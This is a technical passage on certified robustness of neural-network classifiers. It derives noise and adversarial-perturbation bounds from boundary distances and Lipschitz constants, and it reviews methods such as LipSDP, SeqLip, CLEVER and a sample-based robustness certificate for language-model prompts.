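The sub-Gaussian and variance-only bounds are similar at a distance of 2σ, but the difference matters when the error has to be small. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 percent takes only a fifth more distance under the sub-Gaussian assumption than under the Gaussian one, whereas it takes ten times the Gaussian distance if only the variance is known.

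The union bound works with any row of the table. In the running example, it limits the chance of error to 14.6 percent for sub-Gaussian noise and to 30 percent when only the variance is known. Neither case has a matching lower bound, because noise that satisfies either assumption may never reach the boundary.

When there are many coordinates, the Gaussian formula is often a good approximation even if the noise is not Gaussian. The noise component toward the boundary is a sum of many small independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies, as Han and colleagues point out. But the theorem describes a limit as the number of coordinates grows, and it fails if a few coordinates of u_j account for most of its norm. The sub-Gaussian bound is the better choice when the result must be guaranteed.

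If the noise is correlated, the formulas still apply if σ is replaced by the standard deviation of the noise in the direction u_j. For example, suppose a flickering light changes all 784 pixels of an image by the same random amount, with standard deviation σ. For two centres that differ by the same amount on every pixel, the component of the noise toward the boundary has standard deviation 28σ, because the changes add up instead of partly cancelling.

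### Why the length of the noise is a poor guide

Noise shorter than b(z) can't change the label, so the chance of error is at most the chance that the noise is longer than b(z). This bound is almost useless in high dimensions. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squared coordinates, each with mean σ², so the length is typically about σ√n, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ.

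With σ = 1 and a single boundary 2 away, the chance that the noise is longer than 2 is 13.5 percent in two dimensions and 94.7 percent in ten. With 64 features, the noise is typically 8 long, so the bound is practically 1. The true chance of error is 2.28 percent in all three cases, because the extra dimensions lengthen the noise only by adding movement parallel to the boundary.

### The √d gap

The same reasoning explains the √d gap between random and worst-case perturbations and gives its size for any error rate. Take a classifier with no encoder, so that the noise and the boundary are both in the d-dimensional input space. The worst-case perturbation has length b. A random perturbation of length r has a component toward the boundary that is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation r/√d. Its chance of crossing is about Φ(−b√d/r). Setting this equal to a chosen error rate p below one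 half gives

$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{|\Phi^{-1}(p)|}\; b .$$

For p = 1 percent the denominator is 2.33, so on a 784-pixel image a random perturbation must be about 12 times as long as the worst-case one to cause an error 1 percent of the time. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for linear classifiers the ratio is at least √d/√(2 ln(2/p)), which is 8.6 in this example.

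The projection of u_j onto a random m-dimensional subspace has length about √(m/d), so an attacker confined to that subspace needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the boundary distance. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved high-probability bounds on the ratio of perturbation size to boundary distance. These bounds are close together when m is at least 250 but far apart when m is 1, because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only far away.

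For a curved boundary, the gap depends on how far the perturbation moves along the boundary, which is about √d·b for a random perturbation long enough to cross. Over that distance, a boundary that bends like a sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about d·b²/2R. This is small compared with b only if R is much larger than d·b. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries has a condition of the same form, which requires R to be at least 5d/m times the boundary distance, and more when m is small. For a purely random direction and a 784-pixel image, R must be more than 3,900 times b.

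The curvature of a deep network's boundary is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction instead. They used LeNet, a small network, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on full-size photographs from ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, first without restriction and then within a random subspace. The average ratio of the second perturbation's size to the first's was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m), for subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension.

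This is good evidence for partly random noise, but weaker evidence for purely random noise. The measurements did not include that case, because on ImageNet even a hundredth of the full dimension is more than a thousand dimensions. Another demonstration restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. An imperceptible pattern of these words made a network label a photograph "Pineapple".

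Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied how the gap depends on the type of noise. For a linear classifier with weights w and noise drawn uniformly from perturbations up to a given ℓ∞ size, they proved that the ratio of random to worst-case size is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to a constant. This ratio is √d if all the weights have the same magnitude. It is 1 if the classifier uses a single coordinate, because random noise on that coordinate is about as harmful as an attack.

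The two pairs of centres used earlier to compare norms lie between these extremes. The ratio is 28 for the pair that differs slightly on all 784 pixels and 2.8 for the pair that differs on eight pixels. Franceschi and colleagues found that, for Gaussian noise of any shape, the gap depends on how much of the noise's variance lies in the direction of w, as in the flickering-light example.

Their results carry over to a deep network if, near the input, the decision boundary fits between two parallel planes that are close together. To test this, they measured how large the noise had to be to change 1.5 percent of the labels, using a linear digit classifier and VGG-19, the latter on 200 ImageNet photographs. The theory does not determine one constant, so they fitted it on the linear classifier and reused it for VGG-19. The predictions were still close for all the norms they tried. Unlike the experiments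 of Fawzi and colleagues, these used fully random noise.

Franceschi and colleagues also predicted how coarsely one can round a photograph's pixel values before the label VGG-19 assigns changes. In a test on 8,000 photographs, most kept their label with as few as three bits, despite visible distortion. The predictions were less accurate for noise confined to nearly white pixels. On images with many such pixels, the network sometimes tolerated more noise than the upper limit, probably because white pixels often belong to the background, so the direction of the boundary was not random relative to the noise.

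### What a low error rate implies about an attacker

A classifier can have a low error rate under noise even when the input is very close to the decision boundary. For a single flat boundary, solving the exact formula for the distance b gives b = −σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the error rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out a case with the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1 percent of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away. The noise is typically 5.54 long, so an attacker needs a perturbation less than a twentieth of that length.

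For a nearest-centre classifier with one centre per class, the error rate gives a minimum for the distance b. The lower limit on the error rearranges to b ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p), so an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1 guarantees a radius of 0.23. With ten classes, the union bound also shows that b is at most 0.31. However, p is difficult to measure. If 10,000 noisy copies produce no errors, p is below about 0.0003 with 95 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.34. A radius of 0.5 would take about ten million copies without an error. The distance formula gives the exact radius for such a classifier without sampling.

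A deep network has no such guaranteed minimum, because its boundary may be curved. For example, a small ball of misclassified points could lie close to an image. In hundreds of dimensions, random noise would almost never land in the ball, so the measured error rate would be zero, but an attacker who knew where it was could reach it with a small perturbation. Ford and colleagues found a milder case in a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks. It had become more robust to small worst-case perturbations but no more accurate under noise.

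A high error rate is more informative. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if the error rate under noise is p, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. This holds for any classifier, but it applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image.

For clean images, the evidence is experimental. Ford and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, comparing the noise level that caused 1 percent error with the smallest perturbation an attack found. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but the prediction can still be far off for a single image. With noise of σ = 0.08, a photograph of a panda was labelled "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. If the boundary were flat, it would be at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack allowed any wrong label produced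 a different error at 0.024.

Whether a low error rate is good enough depends on where the perturbation comes from. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst case is overly conservative, and argues instead for a compromise called probabilistic robustness, which allows a small proportion of perturbations to change the label. This suits a noisy sensor, but it is risky if someone can try repeatedly, even without knowing anything about the classifier. At the 2.41 percent error rate of the running example, a person who adds fresh random noise on each attempt has a better than even chance of changing the label within 29 attempts.

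## How to extend the bounds through a neural network

The boundary distance and noise bounds so far apply only in the space where the class centres lie. The encoder's Lipschitz constant L converts them into guarantees about perturbations of the input.

### The composition rule

Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant L and the features φ(x) lie at boundary distance b. Then no perturbation shorter than b/L changes the predicted class. The proof takes one line. If ‖δ‖ < b/L, then

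$$\lVert\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert\delta\rVert \;<\; b,$$

so the features move less than the distance to the nearest point where the class changes.

Khan and colleagues prove the rule for any classifier on top of the encoder and any distance measure in the two spaces. They call it "somewhat trivial", but its generality is useful because any valid lower bound on b can replace b. In the running example, if the plane is the feature space of an encoder with L = 4 and an image has features (1, 1), the boundary distance of 2 gives an input radius of 0.5. The hypothesis margin of 1.84 gives 0.46, and the centre-gap bound of 1.59 gives 0.40.

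*Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) combines the rule with the exact distance formula for two classes. With more classes, it applies the formula to the two centres closest to the features, which overstates the radius when a class with a farther centre has a closer boundary. For the earlier point at (2, 0), whose boundaries are 1.5 and 1 away, this gives a radius of 1.5/4 = 0.375 instead of the correct 1/4 = 0.25.

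The radius b/L is exact for an encoder that multiplies every input by L. Other encoders stretch distances by the full factor only in some places and directions, so the true distance to the boundary in input space is usually larger than b/L. Reducing L does not increase the radius if b shrinks by the same factor. For example, dividing all the features and centres by four reduces L from 4 to 1 and b from 2 to 0.5, so the radius stays at 0.5.

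### Score margins and the factor √2

Many networks end in class scores and have no centres. Write F(x) for the list of K scores, L_F for the Lipschitz constant of F, and g(x) for the score margin. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the prediction can't change while

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{g(x)}{\sqrt2\,L_F}.$$

Let v = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores, which has length at most L_F‖δ‖. The lead of the top class y over another class j changes by v_y − v_j. This is the dot product of v with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most √2 L_F‖δ‖.

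When the scores move a given distance, the lead shrinks most if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If the scores move a Euclidean distance of 1 and only the top score falls, the lead shrinks by 1. If the top score falls by about 0.71 and the runner-up rises by about 0.71, the distance is still 1, but the lead shrinks by about 1.41.

The factor depends on what L_F bounds. If L_F bounds each score separately, each can change by up to L_F‖δ‖, and the factor is 2. For other norms, Brau and colleagues give a factor of 2^{1/q}, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, when the ℓp norm measures both the perturbation and the change in scores. This factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1. Once L_F is known, computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, because the margin comes directly from the scores. Many networks end with a softmax layer, which turns the scores into probabilities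 without changing their order, so L_F needs to cover only the layers before it.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer exactly. If the last layer computes F_k = w_k · φ(x) + c_k and the encoder has constant L, the radius is

$$\min_{j\ne y}\;\frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)}{L\,\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}.$$

This is the distance formula for linear classifiers, divided by L. In the running example, with scores of 0, −12 and −24, it gives 12/(4 × 6) = 0.5, as before. The √2 formula instead uses a constant for the whole network, L_F. The last layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 8, so L_F is at most 4 × 8 = 32, which gives a radius of 12/(√2 × 32), or about 0.27. When L_F is calculated as a product like this, the last-layer formula always gives a radius at least as large as the √2 formula does. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the last-layer formula in their experiments.

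### A constant for the neighbourhood of one input

A single constant for the whole input space has to cover the steepest point of the network, even if that point is far from the input in question. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this by looking only within a distance R of the input. Their guarantee holds for every δ with

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p < \min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)}{\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le R}\lVert\nabla F_y(x')-\nabla F_j(x')\rVert_q}\right\},$$

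where ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes in each input coordinate. Any R gives a valid guarantee, so one can choose the R that gives the largest.

Along the straight path from x to x + δ, the lead of class y over class j changes by the integral of its slope. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ‖δ‖_p times the largest slope within distance R of x. The guaranteed radius can't exceed R because the calculation doesn't bound the slope any farther away.

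Suppose there are two classes and the lead is 2. The slope of the lead is at most 1 within a distance of 1 from the input, but reaches 10 farther away. A global constant gives a radius of 2/10 = 0.2, while the local formula with R = 1 gives min(1, 2/1) = 1. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier has this kind of shape, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them. The global constant for such a classifier reflects only the slope in the transitions.

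The formula also uses the slope of the difference between two scores. If both scores rise steeply together, the gap between them doesn't change, but a bound that adds their separate slopes counts both. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds on individual scores. For a deep network, their method has to treat almost every path through the layers separately, so the computation grows quickly with depth.

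Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that using a global constant is not the main source of loss. For a small network with ordinary training, they split the gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation found by an attack into three factors:

| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Training for a larger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated L instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
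| Global constant instead of a local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local guarantee compared with the attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The true constants in this comparison are estimates, because Tsuzuku and colleagues took the steepest slopes they could find and may have missed steeper ones. But the factor of 40 is so much larger than the other two that the calculation of L must cause most of the gap in the ordinary network.

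### Why a large margin alone means little

In Brau and colleagues' ResNet-56 example, an input perturbation of about 0.07 reduced the score margin from 10.2 to zero, an average slope of about 146. The scores' Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 146/√2, or about 103. The margin alone is not enough to infer this bound.

The 1-Lipschitz network in the same comparison had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a score margin of 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. This margin was thirty times smaller than ResNet-56's, but the network's prediction was provably stable over more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 failed.

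A known Lipschitz constant makes the certificate valid but not necessarily close to the true distance. With two classes, the difference between the scores can serve as a single score. If this score is 1-Lipschitz, its size is at most the distance to the boundary, and it is smaller than the distance wherever the slope is below 1. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to have a slope of exactly 1 so that the size of the score equals the distance.

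### Bounding the length of the noise

For random noise in the input, the earlier bound based on the length of the noise still holds, with b/L in place of b:

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\lVert\delta\rVert \ge b/L\big].$$

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale, to each of the d = 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d = 2.8 and rarely differs from that by more than 0.1. The radius in the running example is only 0.5, so practically all noise vectors are longer than the radius, and the bound on the probability of misclassification is practically 1.

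The bound changes from excellent to useless over a narrow range of σ. At σ = 0.008, the noise has a length of about 0.44, and the chance that this length exceeds 0.5 is below one in ten billion. At σ = 0.01, the length is about 0.55, and the bound is again practically 1.

This approach works better with few inputs. In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Zheng (2025) applies it to local differential privacy, where people randomly alter their data before sending it to a service so that the service can't confidently infer the original. Zheng finds a region around the original data in which the label stays the same, then calculates the chance that the altered data remain inside it.

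In Zheng's introductory example, a classifier with a single input assigns class 1 to values between 0.2 and 0.8. A person whose true value is 0.5 adds Laplace noise with scale s. The label stays the same if the noise is within 0.3 of zero, which happens with probability 1 − e^{−0.3/s}. At s = 0.5, this probability is about 45 percent. Raising it to 80 percent requires reducing s to about 0.19, which weakens the privacy protection. The formula holds for every noise level, so a designer can compare privacy settings without rerunning the classifier for each one.

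Zheng's regions limit the change in each coordinate, which becomes a problem in high dimensions. If independent noise has a 99 percent probability of staying within the limit in each coordinate, the probability that it does so in every coordinate is 90 percent for 10 coordinates and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 3,072. Zheng reduces this problem by allowing a different width for each coordinate, but still reports the closest agreement with observed accuracy for low-dimensional inputs. The method finds the regions by statistical testing and needs no Lipschitz constant, so it works on classifiers whose inner workings are secret. However, the tests provide only statistical evidence for the regions, not a proof.

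### Bounding the variation of the margin

A better bound for high dimensions uses the fact that a Lipschitz function varies little under Gaussian noise. For a nearest-centre classifier with one centre per class, define the margin of the noisy input as

$$h(\delta) = \min_{j\ne y}\, b_j\big(\varphi(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here b_j is the exact distance formula, which is negative when the features are closer to μ_j than to μ_y. An error therefore requires h(δ) ≤ 0. Moving the features by some distance changes each b_j by at most that distance, and the same holds for the smallest b_j. Since the encoder stretches input changes by a factor of at most L, h has Lipschitz constant L.

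The Gaussian concentration inequality, a standard theorem of probability, limits how far such a function falls below its mean. Write M for the mean of h(δ) over the noise. Then for any t > 0,

$$\Pr\big[h(\delta)\le M-t\big]\;\le\; e^{-t^2/(2L^2\sigma^2)}.$$

If M is positive, setting t = M gives a bound on the chance of error:

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{M^2}{2L^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

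With L = 4 and σ = 0.05, the product Lσ is 0.2. If the mean margin is 1.5, the exponent is −2.25/0.08, or about −28.1, so the chance of error is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹³, whereas the length bound gave no information about the same noise.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. If h were linear with slope L, the noise would change it by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation Lσ in any number of dimensions. A margin of 1.5 would then equal 7.5 standard deviations, and the exact chance of error would be Φ(−7.5), about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem gives a slightly weaker bound but applies to every function with the same Lipschitz constant, including nonlinear ones. For networks with class scores, M is the mean score margin and √2 L_F replaces L.

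An overestimate of L does more harm here than in the composition rule, because L is squared in the exponent. Replacing L = 4 with a valid but loose value of 40 divides the certified radius by ten. It also divides the exponent by 100, which raises the error bound from 6 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.75.

### The clean-margin mistake

M is the average margin over noisy copies of the input. People sometimes replace it with the clean margin b, which is the margin of the input without noise. In the running example b is 2, so this substitution gives exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². That figure is unjustified because noise can shift the average margin as well as spread individual margins around it.

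The Lipschitz constant gives only a weak limit on the shift. Noise of length ‖δ‖ can reduce the margin by at most L‖δ‖, and the average length is at most σ√d, so

$$M \;\ge\; b - L\sigma\sqrt d .$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 − 4 × 2.77, or about −9.1. The concentration bound needs a positive M, so the clean margin guarantees nothing here.

An encoder can come very close to this worst case. Suppose it maps x + δ to the point (1 + 4‖δ‖, 1). Its Lipschitz constant is 4, and it maps the clean image to (1, 1), which is 2 from the boundary. Noise of length 2.8 in any direction moves the features about 11 units to the right, into the region of the class at (6, 0). Nearly every noisy copy gets the wrong label, although the formula with the clean margin gives an error probability of 2 × 10⁻²².

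For a linear encoder and two classes, the mistake is harmless because the noise averages out and M equals b. With more classes, M is usually a little smaller than b even for a linear encoder, because the margin is the smallest of several distances, and noise that increases one often reduces another.

### Estimating the mean margin

For most networks, M has no formula, but it is easy to estimate by drawing N independent noise vectors, running the network on each noisy copy of the input, and averaging the margins h(δ₁), …, h(δ_N). Every margin is calculated relative to the same class y, so a misclassified copy contributes a negative value.

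The average M̂ may be too high by chance. As a function of all N noise vectors together, it has Lipschitz constant L/√N, so the same concentration inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − α over the samples,

$$M \;\ge\; \hat M - L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}} .$$

With 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the amount subtracted from the sample average is 0.074. If the sample average is 1.58, then M is at least 1.5 with 99.9 percent confidence. Showing an error rate of 6 × 10⁻¹³ with the same confidence by counting errors would require more than ten trillion copies with no errors.

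The saving comes entirely from L. If the stated value of L is too small, the correction and the final bound are both wrong, and 100 samples are too few to reveal the error. There is also a 0.1 percent risk that an unlucky sample has produced a false guarantee. If the guarantee is true, the chance of error in later use is at most 6 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate applies to one input at one noise level, so another image needs its own samples.

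### A sample-based guarantee for language models

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that random changes to a prompt shift a language model's outputs on average as well as spreading them out. They altered the layout of prompts, or added typos, markup and invisible characters, without changing the meaning for a human reader. For many of the 4,096 features that Llama 8B computes before its final layer, the average over altered prompts differed from the value for the original prompt. Llama's accuracy fell by 55 percentage points on one question-answering task and rose by 5 on another task.

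The paper's first guarantee covers a single output of a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, under independent noise between −c and c in each of n coordinates. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that a function falls far from its mean when no single coordinate can change it much. The probability that the output falls at least t below its mean is at most exp(−t²/(2nc²L²)). The factor n makes this bound far weaker than the one for Gaussian noise. With c = 0.05, L = 4, n = 3,072 and a mean margin of 1.5, it guarantees only that the chance of error is at most 99 percent.

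A second guarantee concerns the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives, and it requires no Lipschitz constant. This suits language models, because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues explain. Zhou and colleagues calculate the mean margin M by adding the average shift under prompt changes to the clean margin. They certify a prompt if M is large enough compared with the spread of the margin. The final layer is linear, so only changes along the direction that separates two answers affect the margin, and they need to measure the spread only in that direction. They estimate the range along that direction from half of the sampled variants of each prompt and test the guarantee on the other half.

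The experiments used three open models on classification tasks where the prompt changes had reduced accuracy. A prompt is certified if the answer should stay correct in at least 90 percent of its variants. Zhou and colleagues compared Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the margin, with Hoeffding's, which uses only the margin's range. They also tested a correction that predicts the shift in each answer's score and subtracts it.

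| Model and type of change | Certified by Chebyshev | After correction | Certified by Hoeffding | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, layout | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Olmo 7B, layout | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 8B, layout | 9.4% | 55.7% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Llama 8B, text | 20.7% | 29.5% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Olmo 7B, text | 8.8% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 8B, text | 32.4% | 63.8% | 12.4% | 31.0% |

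Accuracy on variants of the certified prompts was nearly 100 percent, well above the required 90 percent. The guarantee is therefore conservative, and it excludes many prompts that may be just as stable. Correcting the shift raised the certified share in every case but one, with the largest increase for Qwen. However, it also reduced average accuracy on the original prompts by 1.1 to 16.4 percent, depending on the model and the type of change.

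Because the mean and the range come from samples, the guarantee applies only to prompt changes drawn the same way. It does not protect against an attacker who searches for a harmful wording.

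## How to obtain a Lipschitz constant for a deep network

The guarantees for a network's input all require an L at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. One way to get such a value is to calculate an upper bound for an existing network. Another is to design a new network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A third is to keep the network unchanged and take a majority vote over its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. Whatever the network, this vote can change only at a limited rate as the input changes.

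| | Bound an existing network | Build the constant in | Smooth the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable networks | Already trained, without standard attention layers | Designed and trained for the purpose | Any |
| Guarantee | Certain, but often for a tiny radius | Certain | Holds with a stated confidence, and only for the vote |
| Runs of the network per input | 1 | 1 | Hundreds to 100,000 |

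Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks as vacuous. They also say that building the constant into the network reduces accuracy on clean inputs and that smoothing is too slow for real-time use.

### The product of the layers' constants

An ordinary network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed offset, which moves all points equally and so has no effect on distances. The matrix stretches space by different factors along different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with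 zero. It never moves two numbers farther apart, so its constant is 1. When one function follows another, the combined stretch is at most the product of the two, which gives

$$L \;\le\; \lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_m\rVert_2 .$$

This bound takes little computation but can be far too large. Suppose the first layer is diag(2, ½), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer is diag(½, 2), which reverses this scaling. Each has spectral norm 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. But with a ReLU between them, the two layers leave every positive input unchanged, and the true constant is 1.

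The product bound is exact only if each layer's output direction of greatest stretch lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that this is unlikely. Between two layers, ReLU can improve the alignment only by switching some neurons off. For two random directions in a wide layer, the best choice of neurons gives an alignment of only about 1/π. If every layer has a single dominant direction, the product bound is therefore too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five linear layers.

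The refined method, SeqLip, searches each pair of neighbouring layers for the on-off pattern of neurons that gives the largest stretch. Tests of SeqLip used networks with only two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a grid search can find the true constant almost exactly.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
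| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the product is more than 1,000 times the true constant, and the SeqLip estimate is still about 140 times too large. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound is 36 million, so a score margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Changing one colour value by a single step on the 0–255 scale is a perturbation about 20,000 times as large. SeqLip lowered the AlexNet figure to about 5.5 million, but this is not a guaranteed upper bound, because in wide layers its search is not exhaustive and can miss the worst pattern.

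Some of the excess can come from the activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using ¼ instead of 1 makes the product about a million times smaller.

### Tighter bounds for an existing network

Calculating L exactly is impractical for most networks. At almost any input, each ReLU neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change in the input, taken over all the on/off patterns that occur. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that calculating L is NP-hard even for two linear layers with one ReLU layer between them.

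An upper bound needs less information. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which finds one by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient general-purpose solvers. The method uses only the limits on each neuron's slope. If the input to a ReLU neuron changes by v, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and v, so a(v − a) is never negative. Now let u be a change in the network's input and w the resulting change in its output. Suppose there are non-negative numbers λ_i, one for each neuron, for which

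$$\lVert w\rVert^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i (v_i - a_i) \;\le\; \rho\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

for every u and every choice of the a_i. The sum on the left can't be negative for the real network, so ‖w‖² is at most ρ‖u‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The program searches for the λ_i that allow the smallest ρ.

In the example with diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), setting λ₁ = ¼, λ₂ = 4 and ρ = 1 satisfies the inequality, because the right-hand side minus the left is (u₁ − a₁/2)² + (u₂ − 2a₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant of 1, whereas the product bound gives 4.

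A faster version, LipSDP-Layer, uses a single λ for all the neurons in a layer and gives 2.125 in the example. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, a slower version that adds constraints on pairs of neurons, and presented it as the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows by counterexample that this version is not valid, since it accepts an arbitrarily small constant for a wave-shaped function. The added constraints wrongly apply the slope limits to the difference between two neurons. If the inputs to two ReLU neurons both increase by 1, one from 0 and the other from −1, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at zero. The difference between the outputs therefore changes, although the difference between the inputs does not. Later work such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*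 (2025) avoids the error by dropping the constraints on pairs.

How close LipSDP comes to the true constant of a trained network is less clear than the 2019 paper suggests. On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues compared their bounds with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower limit on L. But that norm can exceed L. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, while its two weight matrices multiply to 2. The norm is a lower limit on the LipSDP bound, because that bound must also hold for neurons that copy their input, which satisfy the same slope limits.

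LipSDP is also hard to scale to large networks. The version with one λ per neuron took about 12 minutes on a network with 50,000 hidden neurons. This was possible only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer blocks and multiplied the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) rates methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound. ECLipsE, a successor, solves a small optimization problem for each layer in turn. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and its memory use does not grow with depth.

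Local constants, like those of Hein and Andriushchenko, can be smaller than any global one, but each input needs its own calculation. Within a small ball around an input, many ReLU neurons stay either on or off, so each has a single known slope instead of one that could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer approach to such regions, and one of its variants replaces the semidefinite programs with a closed-form expression.

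### Estimates that can fall below the true constant

Sampling is a shortcut for estimating the Lipschitz constant of a large network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER, a method that measures the slope of the difference between two class scores at many random points in a ball around an input. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record-high observations, to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. Putting this estimate into Hein and Andriushchenko's local formula gives a radius, called the CLEVER score. Weng and colleagues found that the scores of large ImageNet classifiers agreed well with the size of the perturbations that strong attacks needed.

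The CLEVER score does not guarantee robustness, because the network's steepest region may be too small for random points to hit. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. The rounding barely changes the image, so the network remains about as easy to attack as before. But the output changes only where a pixel value crosses from one level to the next, so every sampled slope is zero and the network appears perfectly robust.

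CLEVER assumes that the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps does not. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, there is a 97 percent chance that 10,000 random images, each with 3,072 colour values, will all miss every ramp. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the slopes near an input give no useful information about nearby errors. Gradient masking also defeats attacks that follow the slope, so CLEVER can fail on the same networks as the attacks it was supposed to improve on, and its score does not show when this has happened.

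*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds to the concern that masked slopes can make CLEVER's score misleading. CLEVER takes slopes from the class scores before the softmax layer, so saturation there can't hide them. The paper also argues that a large random sample will probably include points outside any small region of masked slopes, and it treats rounding layers as a separate case. These points make a misleading score less likely for ordinary networks, but a certificate requires a guarantee, so CLEVER is better suited to comparing networks than to certifying them.

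Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem with a system that rejects suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. Their detector can estimate a local constant from a single perturbed copy of the input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every attack they tried within the size limit. But the estimate was large enough in only 62 to 82 percent of cases to prove that the detector had to reject the attack.

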